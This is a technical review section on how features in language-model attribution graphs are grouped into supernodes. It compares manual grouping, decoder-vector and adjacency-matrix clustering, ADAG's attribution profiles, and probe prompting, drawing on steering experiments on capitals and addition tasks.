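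Two of the graphs in *circuit-tracer* show how much discretion annotators have in grouping nodes for the same feature. In the Dallas graph, one layer 20 feature is active on both "Dallas" and "is". The annotators put the "Dallas" node in the "Texas" supernode, with five other features from layers 4 to 19, and left the "is" node ungrouped. In the graph for "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" (Spanish for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays"), a layer 21 feature is active on both "Jordan" and "al", and the annotators put both nodes in the "basketball" supernode.

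The claims may explain the difference. Position matters in the Dallas graph because the claim is about an intermediate step at the word "Dallas". It matters less in the Spanish graph, which is meant to separate the concept of basketball from the language of the answer. But the opposite choices would be just as easy to justify. One could argue that the layer 20 feature represents Texas wherever it fires, and that a basketball feature on "Jordan" recalls a fact while the same feature on the last word helps produce the answer.

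The Spanish graph also has a supernode of thirteen features labelled "Spanish / non-English text". The label describes a context, but all thirteen features are active on the last word, in layers 17 to 25, where output features are common. They might detect Spanish text or promote Spanish words. When the annotators reversed these features and doubled their strength, Gemma continued in English, as we would expect in either case. The label doesn't show which criterion the group is based on, so it is unclear what claim the group supports.

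Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that grouping is subjective but defend it as important for making key mechanisms clear. They don't measure how coherent their supernodes are, and leave readers to judge whether the groups are sensible. Lindsey and colleagues describe their diagrams as "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". *ADAG* points out that because earlier grouping was fully manual, it is unclear in advance what properties a good supernode should have.

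As a precaution, Lindsey and colleagues fix their labels and groups before they measure the results of steering, which prevents them from adjusting a group repeatedly until the experiment works. They could still choose groups that make the graph itself look tidy, because they have to study the graph to form the groups.

Some evidence suggests that hand-made groups are coherent, at least in how their members are described. Patel and colleagues tested the supernodes in fifteen human-annotated graphs from *circuit-tracer*. A language model read a description of a supernode and then tried to pick out the one feature in a list of ten that belonged to it. It succeeded 66.6% of the time, compared with 22.1% for randomly formed groups.

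Some of these failures may be due more to the test than to the groups. The wrong options were features that the annotators had left ungrouped, and some probably resembled the members. The test also uses descriptions based on contexts and promoted tokens, so groups based on edges may score too low. It measures whether members seem to belong together, not whether they play the same role in the mechanism.

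Choosing groups to fit the claim is reasonable when the claim is specific enough to rule some groupings out. For example, any of the three features in the "Digital" group would not have belonged there if it had inhibited "say D_", even though it fired on the same word. The "Michael Jordan" group is harder to fault because its claim is so loose that almost any feature that is active on the name and promotes basketball could be included.

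Applying a fixed rule to every graph would remove much of this freedom. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically, using decoder vectors and the adjacency matrix, but found no automated method that could produce the full range of groupings they needed.

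## Why clustering on decoder vectors or adjacency matrices falls short

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) reports in a single sentence that clustering failed. It doesn't name the clustering algorithms or the graphs used, and it includes no scores or examples of bad clusters.

Their complaint is that clustering didn't cover the full range of groups they needed, but it may still have recovered many of them. They also used cross-layer transcoders, which already combine near-copies of a feature at successive layers. Those copies are probably the easiest features for a clustering algorithm to group, so their graphs may have been harder to cluster than graphs from per-layer transcoders.

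Ameisen and colleagues don't explain the failure either. Any explanation has to be inferred from how the two methods work and from later experiments, most of which use different models and kinds of features.

### Clustering on decoder vectors

This method groups features that write in similar directions:

1. Take the decoder vector d of every feature in the graph.
2. For each pair of features, compute the cosine similarity, cos(i, j) = d(i) · d(j) / (|d(i)| |d(j)|). It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
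3. Give these similarities to a clustering algorithm. A simple one links every pair above a threshold and treats each connected set of features as a cluster.

Comparing decoder vectors takes little compute because it needs only the weights, with no activation statistics or steering, as *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out. It also finds some real structure. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) clustered decoder vectors from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for the language models GPT-2 and Mistral-7B. SAEs resemble transcoders, but they reconstruct the model's activations at one point instead of predicting an MLP's output from its input. For each cluster with more than three members, the study counted the dimensions needed to capture 80% of the variation among the vectors. The median cluster had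 2.18 features per dimension in GPT-2 and 1.67 in Mistral-7B.

Orthogonal vectors would already score about 1.25 to 1.5 on this measure, so the overlap in Mistral-7B is modest. The Mistral clusters also came from linking pairs with a cosine of at least 0.5, which can put dissimilar features in the same cluster. If A and B are 60 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.5), and so are B and C, the algorithm groups all three even though A and C may be 120 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.5.

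A bigger problem for supernodes is that a decoder vector contains no information about what activates the feature. Haiku's 6-and-9 feature and its features for sums ending in 5 may well have similar decoder vectors, but merging them would hide the step from one to the other.

Comparing encoder vectors as well would help here. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) looked for transcoder features that are single neurons of the original model, and it required both the encoder and the decoder to match the same neuron. In most of its transcoders, the matching features formed a distinct cluster, with both cosine similarities above 0.6. But this method tests whether two units are the same, and members of a supernode are often different. The three "Digital" features respond to different uses of the word, so requiring their encoders to match closely could separate them on a prompt where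 they do the same job.

Clustering on decoder vectors also cannot separate two nodes of the same feature. When a feature fires on two words, both nodes have the same decoder vector, so the cosine similarity between them is exactly 1. In the Dallas graph in *circuit-tracer*, the annotators separated the two nodes of the layer 20 feature.

Two features whose decoder vectors have a high cosine similarity can still affect later features differently, because each effect depends on the later feature's encoder vector. For example, if two unit decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9, a unit encoder vector halfway between them has a dot product of 0.97 with each. A unit encoder vector in the same plane but perpendicular to that encoder vector has dot products of +0.22 and −0.22 with the two decoder vectors, so one feature promotes the later feature and the other inhibits it.

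Cross-layer transcoders add a complication, since each feature has several decoder vectors and the number depends on where it starts. The transcoder for the 18-layer model covers 17 layers. A layer 1 feature therefore has 17 decoder vectors and a layer 13 feature has five. Ameisen and colleagues don't say how they compared such features, and every obvious option has a drawback:

- **Join the vectors end to end**, with zeros for the missing layers. If all the decoder vectors have the same length, a layer 1 feature and a layer 13 feature that write identically in all five shared layers still get a cosine of only √(5/17), or about 0.54.
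- **Add the vectors up.** A feature that writes something at one layer and removes it at a later one would then have a sum near zero, although features in between can read what it wrote.
- **Compare only the shared layers.** This ignores twelve of the layer 1 feature's decoder vectors, which may include the ones that matter most.

Finally, features with very different decoders can share the one property that matters on a prompt. An acronym depends on the first letters of words, so a researcher might want to merge all the features for words that start with "a". *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) picked the best SAE feature for each of 23 one- or two-letter prefixes starting with "a", which gave 22 distinct features because two prefixes shared one. The median cosine similarity between their decoder vectors was 0.14 in a dictionary of 32,768 features and 0.008 in one of 131,072. A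 similarity threshold near 0.5 would leave most of these features unmerged, and a larger dictionary makes the problem worse. Some of the 22 features may detect their prefixes poorly, since the comparison set no minimum accuracy, but the result fits the general pattern of feature splitting.

Low similarity between decoder vectors is normal for such dictionaries. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), which studied models trained on gene activity in single cells, found a mean cosine of 0.0007 between decoder vectors. That average is little evidence about small clusters, because most pairs are unrelated anyway. But the researchers gave up on mapping the features by decoder vector and instead mapped which features fire together. The groups formed coherent regions in that map.

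*Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails* adds that two features can together activate a later feature even when each one's decoder has a low cosine with it, because their combined contributions push the residual stream far enough. Ranking features by their cosine with the later feature would therefore miss both.

### Clustering on the adjacency matrix

The adjacency matrix describes what each node does on the prompt, so it avoids several of these problems. To group nodes by their edges:

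1. For each node, take its row of the matrix (its inputs) and its column (its outputs).
2. Join the two into one vector and compute the cosine similarity for each pair of nodes.
3. Cluster the nodes as before.

Two nodes count as similar if the same sources drive them and they affect the same targets. This should work well for the three "Digital" features. It can also separate two nodes of the same feature if they have different neighbours.

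Clusters computed from an adjacency matrix hold for only one prompt. A different prompt activates different features, which changes both the nodes to be grouped and the neighbours used to compare them. The part of the virtual weights that runs straight up the residual stream is the same on every prompt, but many of these weights never matter. Ameisen and colleagues sampled 1,000 features that were active on addition prompts and checked their connections on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together.

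They correct for this by weighting each connection by how often and how strongly the two features fire together:

V′(i→j) = V(i→j) × E[a(i) a(j)] / E[a(j)]

where V is the virtual weight, a is a feature's activation and E is an average over many tokens. This makes the connections easier to interpret. However, it handles inhibition badly, because a feature that reliably switches another one off is rarely active at the same time. The weights also leave out everything that attention moves between positions.

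Pruning also distorts the comparison. The tenfold cut in nodes leaves about a hundredth of the possible node pairs. If edges were spread evenly, the 500-fold cut in edges would therefore also remove roughly four out of five edges between the surviving nodes. Each removed edge becomes a zero in the clustering algorithm's input, so a weak connection that was pruned looks the same as a missing one.

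Pruning also removes edges into less influential nodes first, because it scores each edge by its normalised weight times the target's influence on the output. Suppose two features each get 50%, 30% and 20% of their input from the same three sources, but one has an influence score of 0.10 and the other 0.03. With a cut-off of 0.01, the more influential feature keeps all three edges and the other keeps only the largest. The cosine similarity between their inputs drops from 1 to 0.81, even though both features get their input from the same sources in the same proportions.

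The pruning matrix contains absolute values, so clustering on it ignores whether a feature excites or inhibits its targets. Suppose one feature adds 0.3 to "basketball" and subtracts 0.3 from "football", and another does the reverse. The cosine between their outputs is −1, but taking absolute values changes it to 1, so the algorithm would treat two opposing features as identical. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative. The cosine would then be 0, but a feature that only inhibits others would appear to have no outputs.

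Decoder clustering is better at separating features with opposite effects, because opposite directions have a negative cosine. Patel and colleagues tell the language model that groups their features never to merge "suppress X" with "X". Keeping the signs doesn't always prevent these merges, though. When *ADAG* ran standard clustering algorithms on signed profiles of what drives each feature and what it adds to each output, 10% to 23% of the feature pairs within a cluster had entirely opposite effects.

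Features at different depths also have different sets of possible neighbours, whatever they represent. For example, a layer 20 feature can get input from a layer 10 feature, but a layer 2 feature can't.

This affects near-copies of a feature most. If each of the seven "Copenhagen" features in the earlier chain were connected only to its neighbours in the chain, no two would share a source or a target, so the cosine between every pair would be 0. In a real graph they would share some neighbours and score a little higher, but the method would still tend to separate features that almost any researcher would merge.

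### Densely connected nodes and nodes with similar roles

A different way to cluster an adjacency matrix would keep the Copenhagen chain together. Community detection, as *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) defines it, looks for groups of nodes that are more densely connected to each other than to the rest of the network. One common version maximises a quantity called modularity. It gives each pair of nodes the score

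B(i, j) = A(i, j) − d(i) d(j) / 2m

where A(i, j) is the weight of the edge between them, d is the total weight of a node's edges and m is the total weight of all edges in the network. The score is positive if the two nodes are more strongly connected than we would expect from their totals alone. The algorithm looks for the groups with the highest total score.

This version usually requires dropping the direction of the edges in an attribution graph, and it can fail on examples that grouping by similar roles handles well. The three "Digital" features have no edges between them, so A(i, j) is 0 and B(i, j) is negative for every pair. Splitting up a group of just these three would therefore always raise the score. Community detection can only put them together by including something they connect to, such as the "say D_" features.

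Clustering on the adjacency matrix also tends to merge successive steps of a computation. A strong edge from "Texas" to "say Austin" is evidence that the first feature drives the second, but community detection tends to group strongly connected features together. When it merges these two, the edge between them is hidden inside the supernode, and the graph no longer shows that step.

Ameisen and colleagues want a supernode's members to promote each other and to share downstream effects. Community detection favours only the first property, and clustering by similar roles favours only the second. Ameisen and colleagues don't say which kind of adjacency clustering they tried.

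An invented example based on the Dallas prompt shows how far the results can diverge. The four features below are all plausible parts of such a graph:

| Feature | Active on | Decoder promotes | Strongest edge between these features |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Texas" | "Dallas" | "Texas" | to D |
| B: "Texan cities" | "Dallas" | "Austin", "Houston" | to C |
| C: "say Texas" | "is" | "Texas" | from B |
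| D: "say Austin" | "is" | "Austin" | from A |

Decoder clustering pairs A with C, because both write towards "Texas", and B with D, because both write towards "Austin". Community detection pairs A with D and B with C, because these pairs have the strongest edges between them. Both methods therefore mix the intermediate step (A and B) with the output (C and D). To show that the model identifies the state before it promotes an answer, we need A and B in one group, with C and D outside it.

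Clustering by similar roles would do better here, since "Dallas" drives both A and B, but it would fail on the Copenhagen chain, where community detection succeeds.

### A published comparison with geometric clusters

Birardi compared supernodes with two kinds of geometric cluster in November 2025, in the first version of the probe-prompting paper, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*. His own method groups features by how they respond to a set of specially written prompts. He applied all three methods to the same nodes from one Gemma-2-2B graph, for the prompt "Michael Jordan plays":

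| Measure | Probe prompting | "Cosine" | "Layer adjacency" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in a group peak on the same token | 0.425 | 0.183 | 0.301 |
| Features in a group have similar activations | 0.762 | 0.130 | 0.415 |
| Silhouette score | 0.124 | −0.386 | 0.707 |

The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much closer features are to their own group than to the nearest other group. Probe prompting produced the most consistent behaviour, while layer adjacency produced the most compact clusters.

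These results do not supply the missing evidence for the failure that Ameisen and colleagues reported, because, despite their names, the "cosine" baseline did not use decoder vectors and the "layer adjacency" baseline did not use the adjacency matrix. The "cosine" baseline compared how strongly each feature fired on each token of the original prompt. On such a short prompt, any two features that fire only on "Jordan" have a cosine of 1, whatever they represent. The "layer adjacency" baseline described each feature by its layer and its influence on the output, so it grouped features with similar depth and influence even if they had no neighbours in common.

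The scores also favour probe prompting, because the comparison measures whether grouped features peak on the same tokens, and probe prompting groups features partly by the tokens on which they peak. The negative silhouette score for the "cosine" clusters is odd, because Birardi says he chose their settings to maximise that score. Perhaps he calculated the final score from different data, or the baseline was weak.

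Birardi acknowledges several other limits. He tuned the baselines on the same graph he used for the comparison, did no significance tests and calls the results descriptive. He also notes that the usual graph scores can't show which method groups features best. Replacement, which measures how much of the influence from the prompt to the output runs through the selected features, was 0.49 for all three methods, and completeness was 0.81. These scores depend on which nodes a researcher keeps and hardly at all on how the nodes are grouped.

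In later tests, Patel and colleagues compare their automated groups with human and random ones, and *ADAG* compares different ways of clustering its own profiles. Neither tests clusters of decoder vectors or of the adjacency matrix, so the 2025 report still rests on its writers' experience.

### Why one partition can't serve every claim

Better similarity measures could fix some of these faults, but not all. Most clustering algorithms produce a hard partition, which puts each node in exactly one group. If two claims about the same graph require grouping its nodes differently, no single hard partition can support both.

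Haiku's addition of 36 and 59 is a good example. Ameisen and colleagues found parallel paths, including one for the last digit of the answer and one for its approximate size. Within each path, lookup features combine the two numbers and then drive features for the sum. Four of the features form a grid:

| | Last digit | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| **Lookup** | adds _6 and _9 | adds two numbers of roughly the right size |
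| **Sum** | sum ends in 5 | sum is near 92 |

We would group the features by column to support the claim that the two paths work in parallel, and group the same features by row to support the claim that lookup comes before the sum. Steering supports the first claim. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the whole last-digit path weakened and the path for size stayed mostly intact. The model output 98, with the right first digit but the wrong last one.

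To satisfy both claims, a single partition would have to group the lookup feature for _6 and _9 with "sum ends in 5" for the first claim and with the other lookup feature for the second. Since a node can be in only one group, all three would end up together, and adding the remaining feature would merge the whole grid. The resulting supernode would hide both the parallel paths and the order of the steps. Leaving all four features separate would keep both visible but would not simplify the graph.

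Hierarchical clustering doesn't solve this, although it produces many partitions at once. It starts with single features and merges them step by step, so each partition is nested inside the next. The rows and columns of the grid cut across each other, so once the algorithm has merged two features in the same column, it can't separate them to form rows.

Using one similarity threshold for a whole graph may also rule out groupings that need different levels of detail. On the Dallas prompt, for example, a useful grouping might merge the states neighbouring Texas but keep "Texas" separate. If Texas features are as similar to Louisiana features as Louisiana features are to Oklahoma features, any threshold that merges Louisiana and Oklahoma also merges Texas with them.

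An algorithm could avoid the conflict by producing overlapping groups or a separate partition for each claim. It would then need information about the claim, such as which outputs to compare or which differences to preserve. Neither decoder vectors nor the adjacency matrix contain this information. The adjacency matrix describes only what happened on the prompt, so it is the same whether the researcher is asking about parallel paths or the order of steps.

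## Clustering by what drives a feature and what it changes

Decoder vectors describe what a feature writes, and the adjacency matrix lists its neighbours on one prompt. ADAG (Automatically Describing Attribution Graphs), a method published in April 2026, groups features that agree on two other properties: which words of the prompt drive them, and which possible answers they make more or less likely. It covers the whole process, from tracing the graph to labelling the groups.

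### Locality bias

Researchers usually describe a feature by its strongest activating examples and its direct logit effects. The ADAG team, Aryaman Arora, Zhengxuan Wu, Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann, argue that both have a locality bias, because they describe the feature only at the token where it fires. The examples highlight that token, and the logit effects list the tokens the feature would promote immediately after it. But a feature can depend on information that attention brings in from much earlier in the text, and it can affect an answer many tokens later.

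The team tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a 32-layer chat model from Meta. The eight preceding tokens explained neurons well only in the first three layers. The neurons that contribute most to an output tend to be further from it in early layers than in late ones.

A local description can miss how a neuron affects the output. One neuron in layer 23 of the same model has the automatic description, roughly, "the word 'is' when referring to state capitals", which covers only where it fires. By changing its activation, researchers could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 questions about state capitals. On these questions, the neuron favours the capital over the state.

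The criticism applies less to careful manual work, because a person reading an activating example sees the earlier words as well as the highlighted one and can follow the graph's edges in both directions. The criticism is more serious for automated labelling, where a language model gets a few snippets with highlighted tokens and a list of promoted words.

### Neurons in place of transcoder features

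ADAG's published experiments use single MLP neurons as features, even though polysemantic neurons were the reason for training transcoders. The same four researchers had defended this choice a few months earlier. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how many neurons it takes to make Llama 3.1 8B choose correctly between singular and plural verbs. About 200 were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost completely, which is comparable to the number of sparse autoencoder features needed.

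Earlier studies had compared learned features with the components of the MLP's output vector. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' activations before the MLP combines them into that vector, and this change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Using neurons also requires no extra training and leaves no reconstruction error, so the graph has no error nodes.

They then traced the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and found 257 neurons with high attribution scores. They picked 23 of these with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match those Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku, but they cover only 9% of the neurons in the circuit. The paper describes clustering as an open problem, which the team built ADAG to address.

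### Attribution profiles

ADAG gives every feature an attribution profile on each prompt, consisting of two vectors. The input attribution vector has one entry per prompt token:

input(t) = Σ_d e_d(t) × ∂a/∂e_d(t)

Here a is the feature's activation and e_d(t) is component d of the embedding of token t, the vector that represents the token at the model's input. The gradient ∂a/∂e_d(t) measures how much the activation would change if that component changed slightly. A large positive entry means the token strongly drives the feature.

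The output contribution vector has one entry per candidate output:

output(v) = a × ∂z(v)/∂a

where z(v) is the logit of candidate v. Unlike a direct logit effect, this includes paths that run through other neurons and through attention. A feature that fires on "Dallas" therefore gets credit for what it adds to "Austin" several tokens later.

The team compute both gradients in a linearised copy of the model, using a method called RelP, which freezes attention patterns and normalisation factors much as the local replacement model for transcoders does. RelP also corrects for Llama's gated MLPs, which multiply two functions of the same input and would otherwise cause every contribution to be counted twice. For example, if f(x) = 3x² and x = 2, the output and the gradient are both 12, so multiplying input by gradient gives 24. RelP halves the gradient at each such multiplication, which brings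 the result back to 12, so the contributions add up to the quantity they are meant to explain.

ADAG excludes the start-of-text token from its profiles. In later layers, most of the input attribution goes to this token, probably because attention heads tend to attend to it when no other token is useful. Including it could make unrelated features look alike. Suppose two features each get 10 units of attribution from the start-of-text token, and one gets a further unit from "capital" while the other gets it from "Dallas". The cosine similarity of their input vectors is 0.99 with the start-of-text token and 0 without it.

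### From profiles to supernodes

The clustering works as follows:

1. For each prompt and each pair of features, calculate the cosine similarity of the two input vectors, and separately that of the two output vectors.
2. Replace negative similarities with zero.
3. Combine the input similarity p and the output similarity q with the harmonic mean, 2pq / (p + q).
4. Average the result over all prompts in which both features appear.
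5. Give the resulting table of similarities to a spectral clustering algorithm, which divides the features into k groups.

The harmonic mean is high only if a pair's input and output similarities are both high, and it is zero if either is zero. Suppose two features both promote "Austin" but respond to different words, with an output similarity of 0.9 and an input similarity of 0.1. The harmonic mean is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18, while the arithmetic mean would be 0.5.

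Spectral clustering treats the table as a network in which similar features have strong links. It calculates a short list of coordinates for every feature from the network's Laplacian, a matrix built from the link strengths. Features with many strong links between them end up close together, and a simpler algorithm then divides them into k groups. Two features can therefore share a group without being very similar to each other, if enough other features link them.

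This resembles the role-based clustering of an adjacency matrix, but it compares features by their relation to the input and output instead of by their immediate neighbours. This avoids one problem with adjacency matrices, which is that near-copies of a feature in successive layers may have no neighbours in common. These near-copies all trace back to the same word and forward to the same answers, so their profiles should be similar.

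### Testing the choices in the algorithm

The team compared their algorithm with simpler alternatives on the capitals questions, using k = 16 and k = 64. Some replaced the harmonic mean with an arithmetic mean. Spectral clustering requires nonnegative similarities, so these versions either set negative averages to zero or rescaled every average S to (S + 1)/2. Another alternative used a Laplacian that doesn't correct for how strongly each feature is linked overall.

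Some invented pairs show how much these choices matter:

| Pair | Inputs | Outputs | Harmonic mean | Arithmetic mean, negatives set to zero | Arithmetic mean, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same drivers, opposing effects | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Different drivers, same effects | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Nothing in common | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Rescaling is especially harmful because it gives unrelated features a similarity of 0.5, and features with opposing effects can score above 0.5 if the same words drive them.

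The comparison used three measures: the silhouette score, the share of pairs within a cluster that have entirely opposite effects, and size imbalance, which shows whether a method produces a few huge clusters and many tiny ones. With the chosen method, the share of opposing pairs was 0.1% at k = 16 and 0.0% at k = 64, compared with at least 10% for the simple baselines.

This large improvement on a condition that Ameisen and colleagues care about follows almost directly from how the similarity is defined. If two features have opposite effects on every candidate, their output vectors have a negative cosine. Step 2 sets this to zero, and step 3 then makes the whole similarity zero on that prompt. Such a pair can enter the same cluster only through other features or other prompts. The result confirms that the algorithm keeps opposing features apart, as designed, but gives little evidence about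 whether the clusters correspond to steps in the model's computation.

The silhouette scores are less impressive, at 0.07 for k = 16 and 0.19 for k = 64. A score of 0.07 means a typical feature is barely closer to its own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. One variant had a higher silhouette score, but its clusters were less balanced. This score alone is a poor basis for choosing a method, because one huge cluster and a few isolated outliers can score well and still be useless as a diagram. Even so, the team's description of the clusters as cohesive seems generous. The features probably vary gradually in what drives them and what they do, which would make the boundaries between clusters partly arbitrary.

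### Steering the Dallas clusters

The team clustered the neurons from all the capitals questions together, with k = 64, and then examined single prompts. On the Dallas question, Llama normally answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. The team set the neurons in each of the 25 clusters listed for this prompt to zero, one cluster at a time.

Only one of the 25, "capital city first token", changed the top answer when removed. The model then answered "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%. Removing "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1% and "Atlanta" to 11.8%. Atlanta is the capital of Georgia, and "Oklahoma" may be the start of "Oklahoma City", so the model still seems to have produced a capital, but with less information about which state. Similarly, when Arora and colleagues suppressed their hand-made "Texas" group, the model output the capitals of other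 states.

Two other clusters had smaller but recognisable effects. Removing "capital city initiation" lowered "Austin" to 87.9% and raised "Texas" to 9.3%. Removing "not[southern capitals]", which suppresses southern capitals as answers, raised "Austin" to 98.4%. Removing any one of the other 21 clusters left "Austin" between 94.1% and 96.9%. Many of these have labels about other states, such as "Iowa Cedar Rapids" and "Hawaii Hilo".

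In the earlier study, five of the six hand-made groups changed the top answer. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because Arora and colleagues could choose any multiplier between −4 and 4 for each group, while the ADAG experiment only set activations to zero.

The team also published results for a question about California and one about Georgia, which show how far the Dallas findings generalise. The table gives the top answer after removing each cluster:

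| Cluster set to zero | Texas question | California question | Georgia question |
|---|---|---|---|
| "capital city first token" | "Texas" (93.4%) | "California" (87.1%) | "Georgia" (96.5%) |
| "state name bias" | "Austin" (94.1%) | "Sacramento" (74.2%) | "Atlanta" (43.6%) |
| The cluster named after the state and its city | "Austin" (52.7%) | "Sacramento" (89.1%) | "Georgia" (75.8%) |

The effect of "capital city first token" is consistent. In all three cases, the model names the state instead of the capital. Llama tends to answer the Georgia question incorrectly with "Georgia". Removing the "state name bias" cluster makes "Atlanta" the top answer, as we would expect from the cluster's label.

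The state clusters are less consistent. Removing "Georgia Savannah" reduces "Atlanta" to 5.5% and brings in "Columbia", the capital of South Carolina, so it behaves like its Texas counterpart. But removing "Los Angeles California" hardly affects "Sacramento". Other clusters may also carry the information that Los Angeles is in California, or this cluster may not do what its label suggests. The California result doesn't support assuming that every state has the clear intermediate step seen in the Dallas result.

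The team also used ADAG to study unsafe medical advice. Changing the activity of some clusters made such advice considerably more or less common.

### Labels for the clusters

ADAG uses language models to label clusters. One model describes what drives a cluster, another describes what the cluster promotes or suppresses, and a third condenses the two descriptions into a label of one to three words. To score a description, ADAG has another model predict the cluster's profile from the description alone.

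The team tested this step on eight groups that researchers had chosen by hand in the Dallas circuit, comparing the language models with one expert annotator. On inputs, the models and the annotator scored about the same, averaging 0.77 and 0.78. On outputs, the models scored higher, averaging 0.81 against 0.65. The comparison favours the models because it used the best of 20 descriptions they generated for each group.

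*Circuit-Diff* (2026), which locates factual knowledge in attribution graphs, points out that language models still write and score these labels, even though ADAG replaced the information used for grouping. The same cluster can also have different labels. Cluster 36 is "Los Angeles California" in the steering results but "state tokens" in the list of cluster descriptions. Cluster 0 is "western state capitals" in one and "Montana capitals" in the other. Some of the underlying descriptions of inputs are barely readable. It is therefore safer to judge a cluster by its profile and steering results than by its label.

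### A larger model and a harder task

The appendices report the same capitals experiment on Qwen3 32B, an Alibaba model with about four times as many parameters as Llama. Its Dallas circuit was cleaner than Llama's. Setting clusters to zero left the probability of "Austin" above 99% for 14 of the 16 clusters listed and almost eliminated it for the other two.

Removing the "Austin Dallas capital" cluster reduced the probability of "Austin" to 2.6%. The model then mostly produced "O", "S" or "Sac", which could begin the names of other capitals. Removing the "Sacramento S-capitals" cluster reduced the probability of "Austin" to 1.0%, and the most likely outputs were formatting characters, "City" and "Dallas". The team describe this second cluster as a broad capitals supernode, a description that fits its effect on the Texas question much better than its label does.

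Addition was harder. The team traced all 10,000 sums of two numbers in their dataset, which took about six hours on four GPUs, and grouped the neurons into 256 clusters. The clusters for 18 + 24 have plausible labels. The "sums near 42" cluster is active mainly when the sum is around 40 or 140, and the "correct even operand sums" cluster mainly when the sum is even. The clustering found these patterns without instructions to look for them, and they agree with earlier evidence that Llama adds numbers by combining many rough rules.

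However, the answer stayed 42 whenever the team set a single cluster to zero or doubled it. Without "correct even operand sums", the probabilities of 41 and 43 rose from almost nothing to 2.8% and 1.5%, as we would expect if the cluster helps to rule out odd numbers. Other results fit the clusters' labels less well. For example, removing "sums near 42" left the probability of 42 at 93.8%, about the same as removing clusters with no obvious connection to the sum.

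The weak effects have two possible explanations. The model may use many overlapping rules, in which case no single rule should be essential and even a correct grouping would produce them. Or the clustering may have divided one mechanism among several of the 256 clusters, which would make each look unimportant. The team would need to steer combinations of clusters to tell these explanations apart.

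### What the profiles cannot separate

Because the profiles describe only the two ends of a computation, they can miss the order of the steps in between. For example, a "Dallas" feature might activate a "Texas" feature, which then promotes "Austin". The word "Dallas" drives both features, and both make "Austin" more likely, so their profiles may be almost the same on this prompt. Grouping them into one supernode would hide the evidence for a two-step computation.

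This may have happened in the Dallas graph. Arora and colleagues put neurons from layers 0 and 5 in a "Dallas" group and neurons from layers 6 and 21 in a separate "Texas" group. ADAG's closest match is a single cluster labeled "Dallas Texas". The label doesn't prove that the cluster contains neurons from both groups, but nothing in the method suggests otherwise.

More prompts wouldn't necessarily help separate these features. On a question about Houston, the "Texas" feature should be active and the "Dallas" feature should not, and a researcher would want to use that difference. But step 4 averages only over prompts in which both features appear, so the Houston question doesn't lower their similarity. Haiku's lookup feature for 6 and 9 and its features for sums ending in 5 would raise the same problem, because whenever both are active, the same digits drive them and they support the same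 answers.

Under the same averaging rule, ADAG gives features that never appear together a similarity of zero. This is a problem because narrow features often do the same job on different prompts, as Haiku's "during" features do. Such features could still end up in one cluster, but only if other features linked them. A pair that appears together once with a similarity of 0.9 also counts as much as one that averages 0.9 over all 50 questions, although the evidence for the second is far stronger.

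The researcher also chooses the number of clusters by hand, using 16 or 64 for the capitals questions and 256 for addition. Sixteen clusters are too few for each state in the dataset to have its own, so a separate "Texas" cluster would leave fewer for the other states. Sixty-four are enough for most states, and many of the clusters in the published results do correspond to single states. Whether the diagram shows a step for Texas can therefore depend on the number of clusters as well as on the model. The silhouette score rose between 16 and 64, but this isn't enough to show that 64 is the better choice, because the team preferred a method with a lower score and better-balanced clusters.

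Finally, the evidence comes from neurons. The definition of a profile doesn't require neurons, as *Circuit-Diff* notes, so the same calculation would work for transcoder features. But transcoder features split and absorb one another in ways that neurons don't, and narrower features would probably be active together on fewer prompts, which would make the zero similarities more common. Patel and colleagues have since used ADAG to build neuron graphs for the capitals task, but they grouped the neurons by description instead of by profile.

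## Grouping by probe prompts and by language-model annotators

ADAG compares features by what drives them and what they change within a set of task prompts. Two other automated methods use the same kind of evidence a person uses to label a feature. In probe prompting, researchers test how each feature responds to a few related prompts and group them by fixed rules. In language-model annotation, a language model writes a short description of each feature and then sorts the descriptions into groups.

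### From probe prompts to roles

Birardi and Paulo, who revised *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* in June 2026, apply the method to Gemma-2-2B with a cross-layer transcoder. It has five steps:

1. Keep the features with the most influence on the output, up to 95% of the total. This usually leaves 200 to 700 of them.
2. Have a language model list the concepts behind the prompt and write four or five short prompts about them, called probes.
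3. Run Gemma on the probes and record how strongly each feature fires on each token.
4. Summarise each feature's responses and use the summary to assign it one of four roles.
5. Name each feature after a token, and merge features that have the same role and the same name.

One graph takes 14 to 24 minutes on a single GPU. According to the LessWrong post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a person only has to check the list of concepts.

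For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Wilmington is", the probes include "A major city in Delaware, USA is Wilmington" and "The capital city of Delaware is Dover". The same few concepts appear in different sentences and positions, which helps distinguish a feature for Delaware from one that fires at the end of any statement.

The summary records which token a feature peaks on in each probe, how often it peaks on the same one, and whether its peaks fall on content words such as "Delaware" or on function words such as "is" and "the". It also includes a measure of sparsity:

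sparsity = (peak activation − mean activation) / peak activation

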